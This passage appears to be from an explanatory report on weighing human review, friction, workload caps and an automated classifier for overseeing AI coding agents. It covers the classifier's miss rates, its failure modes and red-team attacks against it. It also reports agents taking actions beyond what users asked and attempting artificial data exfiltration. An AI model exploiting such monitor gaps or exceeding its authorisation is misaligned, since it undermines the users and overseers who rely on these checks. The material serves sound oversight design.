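A break costs wages, so a team can work out the longest break that pays for itself. In the earlier 61-prompt illustration, each unreviewed action carries an expected loss of $5. If a break after the 30th prompt restores the developer completely, the catch rates over the session add up to 8.57 instead of 6.71, which prevents another $9.30 of losses. That covers about six minutes of the developer's time, while Mackworth's half-hour break would cost $45.

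At ten times the stakes, the same break would be worth $93, or about an hour of the developer's time. If the developer can spend the half-hour on other useful work that is restful enough, the break costs almost nothing, which makes rotating between tasks more attractive than idle rest.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation, and shifts that divide long or risky jobs among several people, but they report no trials of these measures. They also suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break. This would work badly for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who would miss most planted errors whether fresh or tired. If a reviewer catches 17% of bad actions when fresh and 5% when tired, a miss multiplies the odds that they are tired by only 0.95/0.83, or 1.14. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, a miss doubles those odds, so the trigger is useful only when reviewers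 catch most errors.

A cap limits review load directly and doesn't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. US law, for example, limits one person to examining 100 cervical smear slides a day. A fixed limit is easy to enforce, but it isn't evidence that accuracy holds up to the hundredth slide or drops soon after it. The slide limit is also little help in deciding how many shell commands one person should review.

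How a company handles the work above the cap matters just as much. If it stops the developer in the illustration after 11 prompts and lets the other 50 actions run without review, it saves $37.50 in time but incurs $24.75 in losses that review would have prevented. At ten times the stakes, it would save the same time but incur $247.50 in losses. In that case, the remaining prompts should go to a fresh colleague or wait until the next day.

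### Friction

Interfaces can also make approval harder, for example by requiring a reason or a second confirmation. Mitchell and colleagues list several versions, including having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's proposal, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These are proposals based on research into human judgment, and they note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

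Some evidence supports using friction selectively. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* cites studies in which doctors accepted more of the critical alerts when the software displayed them more intrusively than the rest. The contrast may have helped, and a hospital would lose it by making every alert intrusive.

There is less evidence that stronger friction helps. In Nasuhara and colleagues' study, doctors overrode 65% of the alerts even though overriding required a password, mostly because they still wanted to prescribe the drugs. Friction can interrupt a careless click, but it won't change the mind of someone who has already considered the danger and disagrees with the alert.

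When reviewers must give a reason, choosing one tends to become just another click. In Alanazi and colleagues' hospital, the most common reason was "will monitor", followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). Both describe what the doctor will do later, and a doctor can choose either without having read the alert. Reasons may still help whoever checks the work next. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) rated them by how useful they were to the pharmacists who verified the prescriptions. But a developer's command usually runs immediately, with no second reviewer to read the reason.

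A second confirmation must also look different from the first. Otherwise, people may click again because they think their first click didn't register, as may have happened with the paroxetine warning in Rotterdam.

Extra friction is worth adding if

bL × Δh > Δc,

where bL is the expected loss from an unreviewed action, Δh is the rise in the catch rate and Δc is the cost of the added time. A ten-second confirmation costs $0.25. At $5 of expected loss per action, it has to raise the catch rate by five percentage points. At $50, half a point is enough. This favours friction on a few risky types of action, which also keeps it unusual enough for people to notice.

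### Automated first review

A classifier can check every action without fatigue. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, read-only actions run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them. The classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive explanations can't influence its decision.

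Anthropic published three error rates for the full system:

| Actions tested | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by the company's employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. These cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Bad actions that nobody noticed aren't among them, and the classifier may do worse on those.

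In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Reviewers who remember what they asked for and are paying attention have an advantage over the classifier in such cases.

Even so, the classifier is cheap for the loss it prevents. If one action in 1,000 is bad and each bad action costs $5,000, the expected loss is $5 per action, and a classifier that misses 17% of bad actions prevents $4.15 of it. If each false block costs $2, false blocks add less than a cent per action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

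The error rates can also improve. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The miss rate across those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Anthropic chose and published all these tests of its own product, so buyers should repeat them on their own work.

In Anthropic's August experiment, people blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or 5% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 11%). Having people check the commands that the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

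With that extra 0.6 of a point, and one bad action in 1,000, a person would catch something the classifier missed about once in 175,000 prompts. At $0.75 a prompt, each of those catches costs about $132,000, with an uncertainty range of roughly $63,000 to $280,000. If prompts took eight seconds instead of 30, the estimate would fall to $35,000. Without a classifier, the same testers would cost about $5,500 per catch. All of these figures exceed $5,000, so none is worth paying to prevent a loss of that size.

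The catch rate depends on whether the person can overrule the classifier. If either one can block a command, they stop 943 of the 1,053, or 90%. If the person can overrule the classifier's blocks and behaves as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both rejected are stopped, or 13%. People would presumably take more care over a command that the software had just flagged as dangerous, but an override button could still undo most of the protection. Anthropic doesn't allow overrides for some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. Auto mode is designed never to approve these, so the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

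Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. In March it warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" there. The August figures don't contradict this, because the testers weren't reviewing carefully. Suppose a specialist spends five minutes on each action, costing $7.50, and catches 60% of what the classifier misses. Each catch then costs about $113,000, slightly less than with a 30-second glance, and the specialist catches more than 11 times as many bad actions. The 60% is an assumption, but the example shows that a slow review of a few actions can be better value than a quick look at all of them.

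### Choosing by loss, base rate and reversibility

A team can apply the same calculation to each type of action its agents take.

1. **Estimate the expected loss.** Multiply the share of these actions that are bad by the average loss from one. If someone would notice the damage and could undo it, the loss is only the cost of noticing and undoing. A file with a saved earlier version qualifies, but a leaked password doesn't.
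2. **Let cheap, reversible actions run.** Keep a record of them and a way back. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which costs nothing when the user has no objection.
3. **Put the other actions through an automated check.** Multiply the expected loss by the check's miss rate to find what is left. With a miss rate of 17%, an expected loss of $5 per action becomes $0.85.
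4. **Add a person only where the rest justifies it.** A 30-second glance that catches 5% of what the check misses pays when more than $15 per action is left. A five-minute review that catches 60% pays above $12.50. On these figures the glance is never the best choice, because wherever it would pay for itself, the careful review saves more.
5. **Forbid what the company could not survive.** An average hides the difference between frequent small losses and one that ends the business. For actions of that kind, use a "never" rule, and have a person carry out the work when it is really necessary.

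The next table applies these steps to four invented cases, using the March miss rate of 17%.

| Action | Bad actions | Loss from each | Expected loss | Left after the check | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file with saved versions | 1 in 100 | $20 | $0.20 | No check | Let it run |
| Send a report to a client | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 | $0.85 | Automated check only |
| Change a live customer database | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 | $34 | Automated check and a five-minute review |
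| Copy all source code to an outside site | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $5,000 | $850 | Forbid it |

For the database, the careful review prevents $20.40 of expected loss and costs $7.50, while a glance would prevent $1.70 and cost $0.75. If only one change in 10,000 were bad, $3.40 of expected loss would remain after the check, and either review would cost more than it saved. When a review's savings are close to its cost, a team should improve its estimate of the base rate before it hires reviewers.

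The reviewer's catch rate needs its own measurement, on planted errors that the automated check has let through. Anthropic's testers did about three times as well on commands that the classifier caught as on those it missed, so a test with ordinary planted errors would greatly overstate how well the reviewer catches what the check misses. About a dozen missed errors for each kind of review would usually be enough to tell a reviewer who catches 60% of them from one who catches 5%.
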